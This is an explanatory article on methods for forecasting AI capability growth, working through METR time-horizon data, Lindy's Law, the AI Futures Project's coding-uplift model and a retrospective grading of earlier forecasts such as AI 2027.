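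A forecaster can update the weights after a new score by multiplying each weight by the probability density its curve gave to that score, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For the release date of Mythos Preview, the exponential predicts 13.7 hours, the straight line 7.4 and the quadratic 5.4. METR's score was 17.4 hours. If the error is a factor of two, this single score raises the exponential's weight from 60% to 97%. If it is a factor of four, the weight rises only to 77%. The 77% figure is more sensible, because METR's interval for Mythos Preview was wider than a factor of two and the trend also varies.

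Weights can come from hindcasts, but hindcasts with ten models are too noisy to tell similar curves apart, so forecasters mostly rely on judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic divided their weights between exponential, superexponential and slowing growth when they forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's version of the model gave a median of 2027 and an 80% interval of 2025 to 2039. He then moved his personal median to 2030 to allow for factors outside the model, a shift as large as many disagreements between published forecasts.

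### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, recommends Lindy's Law to people who don't know what drives a trend. This is the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so in 2026 he would expect it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

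The 22% follows from a single assumption. Suppose that a trend has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total. If we are equally likely to be looking at any moment of its life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least b more years if a/T is no greater than a/(a + b), so:

P(at least b more years) = a / (a + b)

With a = 7 and b = 2, the probability that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% probability that it ends sooner. The probability is 50% when b equals a, so the median remaining time is seven years.

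Alexander describes the seven years as both an average and a median, but the formula above is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, which has an infinite mean. For the mean to be seven more years, the exponent must be 2. The chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median is only 2.9 years. Alexander himself wonders what it would even mean for AI progress to follow a Pareto distribution.

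The start date also matters, because Alexander's rule measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. If the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 was such a change, as Epoch AI's analysis suggests, the current trend was about two years old in autumn 2026. The chance of another change within two years would then be 50%, not 22%. The rule also doesn't predict whether the trend would speed up or slow down.

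People also notice trends when growth has become dramatic rather than at random moments, and that may be late in an S-curve or early in a much longer rise. If someone applied the rule every year to a trend that lasts 20 years, the median forecast would be too short for the first ten years and too long for the last ten. The rule is a useful check on confident claims that a trend will soon end or will last for decades, but any solid knowledge of the causes should replace it.

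### Adding causes

A trend over time combines the effects of more computation, more spending and better methods. If one of these inputs is about to change, the forecast should change too, even if all the past scores lie on a straight line.

Suppose a capability index rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and better software adds 9 points a year. If computation grows fourfold a year, it contributes 10 · log₁₀ 4, or about 6 points, and the index rises about 15 points a year. If growth in computation then slows to twofold a year, it contributes only about 3 points, and the index rises about 12. The split between computation and software is invented, but it shows why limits on the growth of computation matter. Five years of fourfold growth would multiply computation by about 1,000, which is possible only with enough money, chips and electricity.

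The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has built a model of this kind. It combines growth in training computation with software progress, which depends on the number of researchers, the computation available for experiments, and how much AI speeds up the research. Progress in the model slows when computation is short and speeds up as AI automates research. The model's main milestone for coding is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

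In its update of August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the ability needed for this milestone in three ways. One extends METR's time horizons. Another extends AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The forecasters' favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. In its simplest form, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is the current uplift, A the uplift of an automated coder and D the doubling time, then:

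months remaining = D · log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The formula gives 5 · log₂ 19, or 21 months, which falls in spring 2028. In the table, one estimate changes at a time.

| Estimates | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | 21 |
| Current uplift of 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
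| Current uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 for an automated coder | 25 |

The current uplift has the largest effect, although in principle someone could measure it today. The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. In surveys of Anthropic staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend. But the two data points come from different samples. The first is a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because colleagues he trusts felt that progress was slower.

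The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates.

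Much of the final forecast also depends on judgments made outside the model. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the three methods, then adjusts the result for data shortages and for mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. All the forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would not count against them.

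A causal model makes its assumptions visible, but they can still be wrong. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model in December 2025, the median date for full automation of coding moved later by about three to five years, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new data. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both revisions are larger than the change any single METR score should make to a forecast.

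### How past forecasts turned out

In spring 2025, one could make a simple forecast from METR's data using either the seven-month doubling time since 2019 or the 3.5-month doubling time since 2024. The table starts both forecasts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and compares them with later record-setting models.

| Model | Seven-month trend | 3.5-month trend | METR's score |
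|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 hours | 5.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.6 hours | 6.6 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 hours | 9.5 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3.8 hours | 14 hours | 17.4 hours |

The faster trend was closer to the measured scores of all four models, although it was based on only six earlier ones. METR's new tasks explain part of the gap, since they raised GPT-5's score by 55% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's almost unchanged. If we reduce the four scores by the same proportion, they all fall between the two trends, and the last two are still closer to the faster one. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite for other technologies, where longer histories gave better forecasts. A short window works better after a real change in the growth rate, but nobody could be sure in early 2025 that one had happened.

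A panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute was too cautious. It forecast a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but the actual best score was 33%. The panel also expected the best 80% time horizon to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. By May it was already 3 hours 6 minutes. At a doubling time of four months, it would reach 3.4 hours about two weeks later, so that forecast was probably more than half a year too slow.

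AI 2027 erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The August update put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and how the forecasters combined them. At 75%, progress that the scenario expected within a year takes 16 months. The two grades don't show that progress was catching up with the scenario, because the AI Futures Project dropped the older predictions before calculating the second grade.

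The forecasters also graded the scenario's qualitative predictions. They judged that it was right about the rise of automated coding in early 2026 and about China's best models being roughly half a year behind. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and it greatly overestimated how much AI would matter to the public, as measured by one opinion survey. The forecasters also doubted that the leading companies' security had reached the level in the scenario.

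These grades come from the people who made the predictions, and some rest on their own estimates. For instance, they lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario, which made later progress on that measure look slower. A detailed scenario with dates can still be graded, unlike a vague claim that progress will be fast. A result of 75% is easy to misread, because progress can be slower than in AI 2027 and still faster than Lifland expected. The scenario had a superhuman coder in 2027, while his median in April 2025 was 2030.

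Simple extrapolation of recent data did well, while the panel's forecasts were too low and the most detailed scenario predicted progress that was too fast. These results aren't enough to rank the methods, because all the forecasts covered less than two years and were tested on many of the same models. One unusually strong or weak release could have changed several results together.

### A template for a forecast

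A useful forecast includes its data, scale, curves and interval, and specifies in advance what result would change it. Someone could have made the example forecast below at the start of February 2026 from METR's three scores. It uses the 6.5-fold error taken from other technologies instead of the factor of two in the mixture example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | What will be METR's highest 50% time horizon for a model released by 5 February 2027? |
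| Data | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each uncertain by about a factor of two |
| Scale | Logarithm of the horizon for measuring errors, because growth has been closer to exponential over the long run |
| Curves and weights | Exponential two-thirds, straight line in minutes one-third, quadratic rejected as implausible |
| Error around each curve | A factor of 6.5 in each direction after one year |
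| Forecast | Median of about 50 hours, 80% interval of 7 to 250 hours |
| Causes to watch | Growth in training computation, new training methods, AI's contribution to research |
| Result that would change it | A record in April near 14 hours favours the exponential, and one near 7 hours favours the straight line |
| How to settle it | Use METR's current task set, and cancel the question if that set cannot measure the best model |

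The last row matters because METR considered scores above 16 hours unreliable on its tasks at the time. More than half of the forecast's probability lies above that level, so checking the most likely outcomes would have required longer tasks.
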